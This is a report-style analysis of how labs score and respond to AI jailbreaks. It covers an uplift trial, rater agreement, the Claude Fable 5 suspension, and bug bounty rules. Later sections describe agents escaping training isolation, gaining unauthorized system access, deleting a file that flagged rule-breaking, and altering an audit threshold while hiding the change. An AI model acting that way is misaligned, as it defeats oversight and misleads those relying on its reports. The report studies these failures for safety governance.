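Even perfect agreement about a response doesn't show that the response would help anyone do harm. The most direct test is to give some people access to a model, withhold it from others and compare what they achieve. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

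The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks between June and August 2025. Their five tasks modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet with language models and 76 to use it without them. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant was in.

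The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance. Participants with models tended to get further through the steps of each task even when they didn't finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

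With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62.

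Measured uplift also depends on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and did coding tasks on a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is consistent with the laboratory result, because a person can get the right answer from a model and still spoil the experiment. A scorer who judges a jailbreak's uplift from the text alone may therefore overestimate it when the attack needs practical skill. Practical skill is less of a barrier in hacking, where an agent can run the code itself, so the laboratory result is a poor guide to case B.

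Hong and colleagues' trial can't settle how much uplift the models of late 2026 provide. Participants did most of their work with models that were current in mid-2025, and had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Models have improved greatly since then, and people have had more practice using them. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for the model to examine, so they may have missed useful help. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, especially for models connected to specialized tools. The trial also didn't cover trained biologists, who are better able to spot a model's mistakes and ask useful follow-up questions.

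The trial's baseline is also out of date. Its control group had internet access but no language models, whereas an attacker in late 2026 can download a capable one. A lab scoring a jailbreak needs to know how much its own model helps an attacker who could already use other models, and measuring that would take a control group with access to those models.

A lab can't run an eight-week trial for every report, but it could use occasional trials to check its scorers. Before each trial, the scorers would predict how much the model would help the participants. If the predicted gains were consistently much larger than the actual gains, the lab would know its capability scores were too high.

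Ease of exploitation is simpler to measure than uplift. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that an attacker using FAR.AI's own tools would spend from $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 to more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A check with 20 past reports

A team can test the reliability of its own scale in a day or two. It chooses 20 past reports of varying severity, including data leaks, jailbreaks and accidents. Someone who won't be scoring removes the original scores and any mention of what happened afterward. Two scorers then rate each report independently, using the same written definitions and, for jailbreaks, the same baseline. They rate exposed assets and enabled harm separately, because a combined score could hide disagreement about either one.

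Suppose the harm ratings come out as follows. Each cell is a number of reports.

| | Second scorer: Low | Second scorer: Medium | Second scorer: High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer: Low | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| First scorer: Medium | 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| First scorer: High | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

The scorers agree on 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 reports, or 75%. Some of that agreement is luck. If each scorer had handed out the same number of Lows, Mediums and Highs at random, they would have agreed on a share of (0.35 × 0.40) + (0.40 × 0.35) + (0.25 × 0.25) = 0.34 of the reports. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

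κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, κ = (0.75 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Wunder and colleagues used kappa to check how consistently they had sorted participants' comments, and called values above 0.4 moderate and values above 0.75 substantial. By that standard, 0.62 is moderate.

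Twenty reports give only a rough estimate of kappa. An approximate 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from 0.33 to 0.91, so the team could detect a very bad scale but couldn't tell a mediocre one from an excellent one. Scoring 80 reports would make the interval about half as wide.

Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between Low and High the same as one between Low and Medium. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the scores are close. If adjacent levels earn half credit, kappa in this example rises to 0.70, because the scorers were never more than one level apart. A team should decide which version to use before it sees the results.

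The mix of reports also affects kappa. Suppose both scorers rate 18 of the 20 reports Low, and each rates a different one of the remaining two High. They agree on 90% of the reports, yet kappa is −0.05, because two people who rate nearly everything Low would agree about that often by chance. They also never agree that a report is severe, and agreement matters most for severe reports.

The scorers should then discuss the five reports on which they disagreed. If they relied on different facts, such as whether the jailbreak worked on a second try, the reporting form needs to collect those facts. If they had the same facts but chose different levels, the definitions need a clearer example. The team can then reveal what happened after each report and check whether those that led to serious harm had scored higher. This is only a weak test of validity, because few past reports will have led to serious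 harm and the team's repairs may have prevented some harm. A few months later, the same two people can score the same reports in a new order to check whether each gives the same scores as before.

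## Turning a score into a response

After scoring a jailbreak, a lab has to decide how quickly to fix it, whom to tell and whether to keep the model available in the meantime. The severity level should guide these decisions but can't settle them all. Two equally severe jailbreaks may need different responses if one takes an hour to block and the other a month.

### What a level should trigger

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists several possible measures. A lab can patch the jailbreak, correct its safeguards more broadly, restrict access to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. CNAS recommends stronger and faster responses to higher risks but doesn't tie each measure to a level. A lab could use conditions like these:

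| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A repair deadline | For any jailbreak above the lowest level, with less time at higher levels | A hurried repair may block many harmless requests |
| A temporary block on some kinds of request | Attackers could do severe harm before the full repair is ready | Legitimate users lose the same function |
| Notice to other labs | The technique works on their models, or probably would | More people learn the technique |
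| Notice to government | People outside the lab may need to protect themselves | Officials may act on an early, incomplete report |
| Withdrawal of the model | Severe harm is likely, no smaller measure would prevent it, and attackers couldn't get the same help elsewhere | Every user loses the model |

Whether to notify other labs depends more on how widely the technique works than on how severe it is. A moderate jailbreak that works on eight companies' models should be reported to all eight, while a critical one that exploits a quirk in a single lab's safeguards may not need to be reported to anyone else.

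Whether to withdraw a model depends heavily on capability gain, the CJS axis that compares the jailbroken model with existing tools. If a free model gives attackers the same help, withdrawing the jailbroken one takes a tool away from defenders and barely hinders attackers. CNAS points out that a government can also help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target, which would be useful even if nobody could fix the jailbreak.

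Companies have made few public promises about timing. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

Under this promise, the clock starts only when the lab confirms the severity. If a reporter thinks a jailbreak is critical and the lab disagrees, the lab can spend weeks arguing without missing a deadline. It would be better to start the clock when the report arrives and assign a provisional level after a quick first check.

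### Repairing a safeguard

Installing a software patch should stop the attack it targets, but a jailbreak usually has no single faulty line of code to correct. One common repair is to train a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognize the technique. This makes the jailbreak succeed less often but may not stop it completely.

The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 suspension blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. The real danger is probably smaller, because Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and 99 blocked requests from one account ought to attract attention. But the 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and a variation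 might succeed more often.

The repair also affects people who never tried to misuse the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Even a small error rate can matter because harmless requests are so much more common than attacks. If a model receives 10 million harmless coding requests and 1,000 jailbreak attempts a day, a classifier that catches 99% of the attempts but also blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests would block 990 attempts and 10,000 harmless requests, so about ten of every eleven blocked requests would be harmless.

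Fable 5 reduces this problem by notifying the user of the block and sending the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Security teams are still likely to be affected most, because their work looks so much like an attacker's. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, wrote that any fix for the Fable 5 finding would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

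A lab that runs a model on its own servers can update safeguards for every user at once, whereas a software patch protects customers only after they install it. The lab can also adjust how strictly a classifier blocks requests. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", and can make this margin larger or smaller. A lab could widen the margin temporarily while it trains a more precise classifier. It should set a date for reviewing the wider margin, or each new report could leave the model permanently less useful.

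Repairing a low-severity jailbreak could do more harm than the jailbreak itself, because a new classifier may also block legitimate requests. A lab should estimate how many it will block before deciding whether to deploy the classifier.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong cybersecurity safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. That week, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way around its safeguards and told Anthropic.

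Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the White House learned of the finding on June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a scheduled call with officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day.

On June 12 the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the demand came without warning and that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. According to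 CNAS, the US government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. Two days later, Politico's *White House Works With Anthropic on AI Model Security Rules* (2026) reported that the two sides were developing a framework to assess the severity of security flaws in new models and guide government intervention. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

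### The dispute over severity

Anthropic gave its position on the day of the suspension in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that it had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It objected to recalling a widely used product over one narrow jailbreak, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

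In its fuller account on June 30, Anthropic added that Fable 5 had, in one case, also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It said that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, and that the reported technique only gave access to routine defensive work. It still trained the new classifier to block the technique. By its own assessment, Anthropic responded to a minor finding with a fix that inconvenienced legitimate users. This makes sense as a way to end the suspension, but it shows that severity alone didn't determine the response.

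Government officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but said it "should be easily resolved". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He didn't say in the statement whether the original finding had been as serious as officials first thought.

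Amazon didn't publicly rate the finding. Its spokesperson told Herrera and Nolan that governments often ask the company about security risks and that "we don't share the details of these discussions". Two people familiar with Amazon said that Jassy had also raised concerns with Bessent about the cyber capabilities of all leading models. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious financial reason to exaggerate a problem with Fable 5.

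Many outside security experts sided with Anthropic. At Anthropic's request, Moussouris reviewed Amazon's report. According to Fortune (2026), she concluded that the jailbreak was easy but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. In a post on Luta Security's website, she called on the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter with the same aim, which nearly 150 security leaders signed. Stamos had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models.

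These experts had some stake in the outcome, since many security professionals wanted to use the models. But their judgment is still useful evidence because they know what attackers can already do.

### What the scores would have told officials

An asset-based score would have been of little use to the officials. A CVSS scorer could have given the jailbreak either 0.0 or 5.3, as in case B, the jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks. Neither score depends on whether other models could do the same thing, which was the main point in dispute. The vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found could have had high CVSS scores, but those scores would describe the software containing them, not the danger of the jailbreak.

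A harm-based score would have directed the officials to ask whether Fable 5 gave attackers something that other models couldn't. If Anthropic's tests were correct and complete, it didn't, so the capability gain was 0 and the jailbreak was CJS-0. If it did, the jailbreak could have received a much higher level, especially because it was easy to use. Scoring the finding wouldn't have ended the disagreement by itself, but both sides would have known to test the same tasks on the same list of models.

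The score could also have changed during the dispute. On June 12 only a few people knew the technique, but by June 15 it had appeared in the press. Unless the capability gain was 0, this publicity would have raised the sum of the four CJS scores.

It is less certain that a low score would have prevented the suspension. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials also worried about who had access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China. A severity score for one jailbreak doesn't address those concerns.

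Several facts that would help outsiders judge the decision remain private:

- the full contents of Amazon's report
- exactly what Jassy told Bessent
- the government's own assessment of the danger
- the details of the tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body

Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". This supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were good in general, but it doesn't show how dangerous the reported technique was.

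Outsiders may not be able to check the government's future decisions either. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in August, officials reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but declined to publish it. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, objected that the public can't scrutinize the benchmarks companies have to meet.

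### Who should decide the level

Labs usually score reports about their own models. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that this lets labs contest the severity of a finding and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Labs often use rubrics that reporters can't see, and one lab may barely respond to a finding that another would give its highest rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think labs have an incentive to understate severity because labs like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. A lab may also fear that acknowledging a report will create evidence for a later lawsuit.

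Their evidence comes largely from Gleave's work at FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper's own reports to labs. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a lab should have a person read a report like that.

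Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs to publish their rubrics in enough detail for an expert to apply them. If a reporter disputed a score, an independent expert would review it. A lab could still override the expert, but its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. Routinely rejecting outside assessments would then damage the lab's reputation.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would score reports by one standard, notify all affected labs and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the labs a limited period to fix their models before the reporter could publish. It would also publish how long each lab took. It would be more neutral than a lab, but it would depend on the labs' cooperation unless a law required them to participate.

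CNAS proposes giving the job to government agencies instead. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from different companies and rate their severity. They would also meet with labs every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. The cross-company tests would be particularly useful, because tests like these could have settled the main factual question about Fable 5.

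The agencies would rate how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting content is, how many people can obtain the technique, and whether it works for a single answer, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. CJS has no separate axis for how long a jailbreak keeps working. Duration matters because a jailbreak that lasts for one answer may be of little use to someone who needs an agent to work for hours.

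A government scorer has its own biases. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models and had labeled the company a supply chain risk. A company in that position could reasonably doubt that officials would score it fairly. The CNAS proposal partly addresses this by having technical staff report how dangerous a jailbreak was and other officials decide what to do. Publishing the assessment after the jailbreak is fixed would let outsiders check whether the officials had followed it.

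### Why labs want to keep the decision

Labs have some good reasons to score their own models. They can run a model without its safeguards, search their logs for other uses of a technique and test a repair before deploying it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and giving an outside scorer the same access would expose those customers' conversations to another organization.

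Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published a month before the Fable 5 dispute, warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies haven't had time to find the cause. It also argues that broad definitions would send regulators too many minor reports, and that companies should help write the definitions they will have to follow. The Forum represents the companies that such rules would bind, so it has an interest in narrow rules. But the 90-minute deadline for Fable 5 is a good example of the problem with short deadlines.

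Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its vulnerability program, saying that fixing them requires long-term work by people in several disciplines. It asks users to report bad answers through the product instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools and found a way to report a particular answer but not to describe a jailbreak technique.

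Anthropic said during the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for independent testing. Anthropic still decides which jailbreaks are significant.

The labs' reasons justify letting them make the first assessment and start repairs immediately, but are much weaker grounds for refusing an appeal. An outside expert could review a disputed score a week later without delaying the repair, often with a redacted report instead of full access to the lab's logs.

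### Sharing information between labs

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, so the first lab to receive a report can help the rest by sharing it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the initial program. The agreement explicitly covers jailbreaks and lets recipients use the information only for safety and security, such as improving a classifier or preparing for an incident.

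The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting and incident response. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions. An incident report is a formal notice to a government after a particular event, and a response is the work of containing the damage. The Forum fears that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a weakness automatically creates a duty to report it to a regulator. It therefore recommends voluntary sharing for near misses and other low-severity events.

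This is a reasonable concern, but voluntary sharing would leave regulators dependent on companies for early warnings. The Fable 5 case shows that a channel between companies isn't enough. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, but senior officials first heard about the finding during a phone call about something else. A June 2026 executive order set up a government clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Axios expected it to handle jailbreak reports too. A clear rule about when labs must notify the clearinghouse would be more reliable than leaving officials to find out by chance.

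Confidentiality agreements can block sharing too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers who join OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks can't disclose their findings elsewhere without permission. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that affects several labs may be unable to tell the others. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers report the same technique to other affected companies, which is a better rule for any jailbreak that might work on more than one model. The Forum says its sharing agreement has led to concrete safety improvements. Published figures on how often companies use it would help outsiders judge whether it makes up for these restrictions.

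### OpenAI's account of its practice

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company handles failures from training through public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI investigates safeguard failures whether or not anyone was harmed, and discloses them publicly when it considers disclosure possible and appropriate.

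Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree about disclosing it, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group decides. A safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's risk decisions. Employees can therefore challenge a manager who wants to keep an incident private, but the final decision stays within the organization.

OpenAI also described a September 20 incident in which an agent in training got around its isolation from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking the alert three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the task about two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers of its systems.

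OpenAI now has a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This is useful only if someone gives the instruction quickly. In the September incident, the software raised the alarm in minutes, and most of the delay came between the start of human review and the decision to stop. A lab could shorten that delay by deciding in advance which alerts justify an immediate stop, and letting the person on duty order it without waiting for a final severity score.

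## Reading a lab's threat model from its scales and bounties

A threat model is an organization's account of who might cause harm, by what means, and what it must protect. Labs describe parts of theirs in public documents. Their bug bounty rules are useful separate evidence, because checking and paying for reports costs a lab money and staff time. To compare labs, a reader can list five things for each one:

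- which reports it accepts
- which reports it excludes
- how it grades each kind of report
- what it pays
- which team receives the report

A lab that excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty may still take them seriously but assign them to another team.

Excluding jailbreaks is also so common that a reader can infer little about any one lab from it. Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Vendors most consistently accepted reports about data access, authorization and model extraction, and most often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. A reader can learn more from how a lab departs from this pattern.

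### What the labs pay for

The highest rewards are for security flaws. OpenAI pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws in its core products, such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

In March, OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that may not count as security flaws, including harmful actions by agents. The top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward in its private biology program to $50,000.

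Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for biology jailbreaks, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes Google's program for its AI products.

| Program | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | An exceptional critical flaw | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses |
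| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak that defeats a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | A severe, consistently reproducible problem, with suggested repairs | $7,500 |
| Anthropic, biology | A new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions | $35,000 |
| Anthropic, hacking | A jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 | No payment |
| Google, AI products | An attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |

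OpenAI pays at most $30,000 before bonuses for an ordinary critical software flaw, which is less than it pays for a universal biology jailbreak. Its top security payment of $172,000 is more than three times the biology reward, so comparing only those two figures would make OpenAI seem to value software flaws far more highly than biology jailbreaks. The public safety program's maximum is about a twenty-third of the top security payment.

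Actual payments are a better guide to a lab's threat model than maximum rewards. The Effective Altruism Forum essay, written before OpenAI doubled the biology reward, reports that the safety program had rewarded only six reports and that its recent average payment was $250, the minimum. The essay's main explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already mostly robust, but it also suggests that few people knew about the program or that OpenAI was trying to limit its costs.

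Anthropic's bounties show that payment isn't a direct measure of a lab's concern. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas, including hacking. By 2025, it was offering up to $25,000, but only for jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). When it opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 in 2026, it offered no money. Anthropic probably hadn't become less worried about hacking, since its models had become much better at it and a reported cyber jailbreak had just led to the suspension of Fable 5.

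### What they exclude

| Lab | What the main bounty rules exclude | Where excluded reports can go | Severity level for content failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks, and policy bypasses with no demonstrable impact | Private programs for certain harms, which require an application | No public scale |
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations | An email address for model safety reports | CJS, for hacking only |
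| Google | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and other content problems | Feedback tools inside its products | None in the reward program |
| Microsoft | Prompt injections that affect only the attacker, and hallucinated code execution or prompt leaks | Its security response center, for content it considers in scope | None |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Model issues, including jailbreaks | Its safety team, by email | None in the bounty program |

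Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta's program also excludes jailbreaks and content problems. Like Google's and SpaceXAI's, it focuses on traditional flaws, such as those that expose company data or other users' accounts.

Google excludes content problems from its reward program partly because they require long-term work. It also says that a reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", because the program is mainly meant to bring in reports of security flaws and abuse and reward them promptly. According to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, OpenAI also points to how hard content problems are to fix, calling disallowed content "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

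Google's reasons for excluding harmful content concern how to handle reports and fix failures. Google doesn't say that harmful content is less severe than a data leak, so the exclusion is poor evidence that it thinks so. The reasons are stronger for some failures than for others. Google's in-product feedback, which should include details of the model and context, may be enough for a wrong answer about a medicine, but not for a universal jailbreak, where the technique matters most.

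Google and Microsoft both judge prompt injection by its effect. Google excludes prompt injection as a content problem but pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data without the user's approval. Microsoft has excluded injections whose output only the attacker sees. Reporting the same hidden instruction could therefore earn a large reward or nothing, depending on whether it affects someone else's data. This is asset-based reasoning because the effect that counts is damage to an account or its contents.

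Some exclusions use harm-based reasoning. OpenAI's safety program excludes jailbreaks that produce information that is easy to find with a search engine. An earlier version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were "already possible with other tools". Both rules compare the model's help with a baseline, as CJS does for capability gain, but only to decide whether a report is eligible.

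Microsoft says it assigns no severity levels to harmful content "at this stage" and invites reports of safety problems and harm to society, so it may add levels later. Until then, readers can't tell from its list how much more seriously it takes help with nuclear weapons than offensive language.

A lab's choice of who receives reports can also show a change in its approach. OpenAI's safety and security teams both sort reports to the Safety Bug Bounty and can pass them to each other, which should help with failures like case A, where a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant leak files. In February 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* directed jailbreak reports to a general user safety address. By May 2026, its security bounty rules listed an address specifically for model bugs. This is weak evidence of a more organized process, because a new address doesn't show how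 many people read the reports.

### The attacker and the victim

Asset-based scoring treats the lab and its customers as the victims and an outsider as the attacker. Anthropic's security bounty fits this description because it covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, and its stated priority is the security of Anthropic's systems and user data. A lab with this threat model would invest in access controls and software fixes. It would have little reason to worry about a paying customer who uses their own account to ask for help with a cyberattack, as in case B.

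Under harm-based scoring, that customer is a possible attacker and the public is the victim. For example, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. A lab that fears this has reasons to screen requests, investigate conversations and check who its customers are. In its safeguards plan, Anthropic describes manually vetting users who get models without the usual blocking classifiers, checking whether their organizations are legitimate and how well they protect information. Honest users lose some privacy and convenience under these measures, which mostly doesn't happen with asset-based defenses.

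A single lab can use both threat models, and a program's name may not show which one applies. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty lists harmful behavior by agents, exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information (including information about how its models reason), and evasion of account controls such as bans. Reports of exposed information help protect an asset of OpenAI's, while reports of evasion could help protect either the company or the public, since some banned users may be dangerous.

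An asset-based rating doesn't show why a lab values the asset. A lab might rate the theft of model weights as critical because it would lose a trade secret, or because the thief could remove the safeguards and help other people do harm. To tell these reasons apart, a reader could check whether the lab gives equal protection to an older model with little commercial value but dangerous abilities.

### When the threat comes from the model

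Neither kind of scale, as labs usually write it, treats the model itself as the source of the threat, even though a model might deceive its user or exceed its permissions without being asked to. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes closest to paying for reports of such behavior. It accepts reports of an agent taking a potentially harmful action if they show "plausible and material harm", and this category doesn't require an attacker. A report could qualify if OpenAI's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during routine work, as in case D.

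The published categories don't mention deception. An agent that falsely reported its code had passed every test might not qualify unless someone could show the false report led to material harm. Google's program has a "rogue actions" category for attacks that make an AI product act against the victim, but it excludes alignment issues, which include models pursuing goals nobody gave them.

Palisade Research, an outside AI safety organization, has paid specifically for examples of this kind of behavior. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes Palisade's five-week contest in August and September 2025. Participants submitted a prompt and a self-contained computer environment. The organizers ran an agent in each environment, used a language model to look for misbehavior in the logs, then reviewed all the examples themselves. They received 295 submissions and rewarded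 nine, paying $250 to $1,000 for each and $3,750 in total.

In one winning entry, an agent had to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving disks between stacks, without writing a program. The agent wrote one anyway. When the puzzle software detected this and created a file marking the game as invalid, the agent tried to delete the file. In another winning entry, an agent had to audit financial transactions and pass an automated check. It lowered the threshold for a suspicious transaction from 10,000 to 1,000 and edited the number of anomalies in the report. In later answers, it didn't disclose that it had changed the threshold.

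These examples show that outsiders can document unauthorized behavior well enough for someone else to reproduce it. They don't show how often agents misbehave, because participants could revise their prompts until one did. The awards aren't severity scores either, because the organizers wanted novelty and "viral potential" as well as genuine harm. A dangerous failure could have lost to a less harmful one that was more entertaining.

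*Xodarap's Shortform* describes a smaller experiment that offered various models cash to report their own misalignment. In one round, only Gemini 2.5 Flash reported any, and it asked for the money to go to MIRI, an AI safety nonprofit. A model can produce such a report whether or not it is true, so these reports would need independent evidence before anyone scored them.

Most labs don't offer such rewards, but they may still take the danger seriously, because some of the most worrying behavior happens during training and testing, where outsiders can't see it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its test transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test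 environment. A public bounty probably wouldn't have found either lab's incidents. Bounty rules are therefore much better evidence about threats from outsiders than about threats from models inside a lab.

### Comparison with frontier safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which labs explain how they will manage their models' most extreme dangers. Labs revise them often, and the versions in the table are from 2025.

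| Lab and framework | Main dangers | How its reporting rules treat them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | Pays for biology jailbreaks in a private program |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | CBRN weapons, automated AI research | Pays for biology jailbreaks in a private program |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, models that undermine human control | Google's AI reward program excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues |
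| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | CBRN weapons, hacking, highly autonomous models | Investigates some harmful content, without severity levels |
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Excludes jailbreaks |
| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | Malicious use, loss of control | Sends jailbreaks to the safety team, outside the bounty program |

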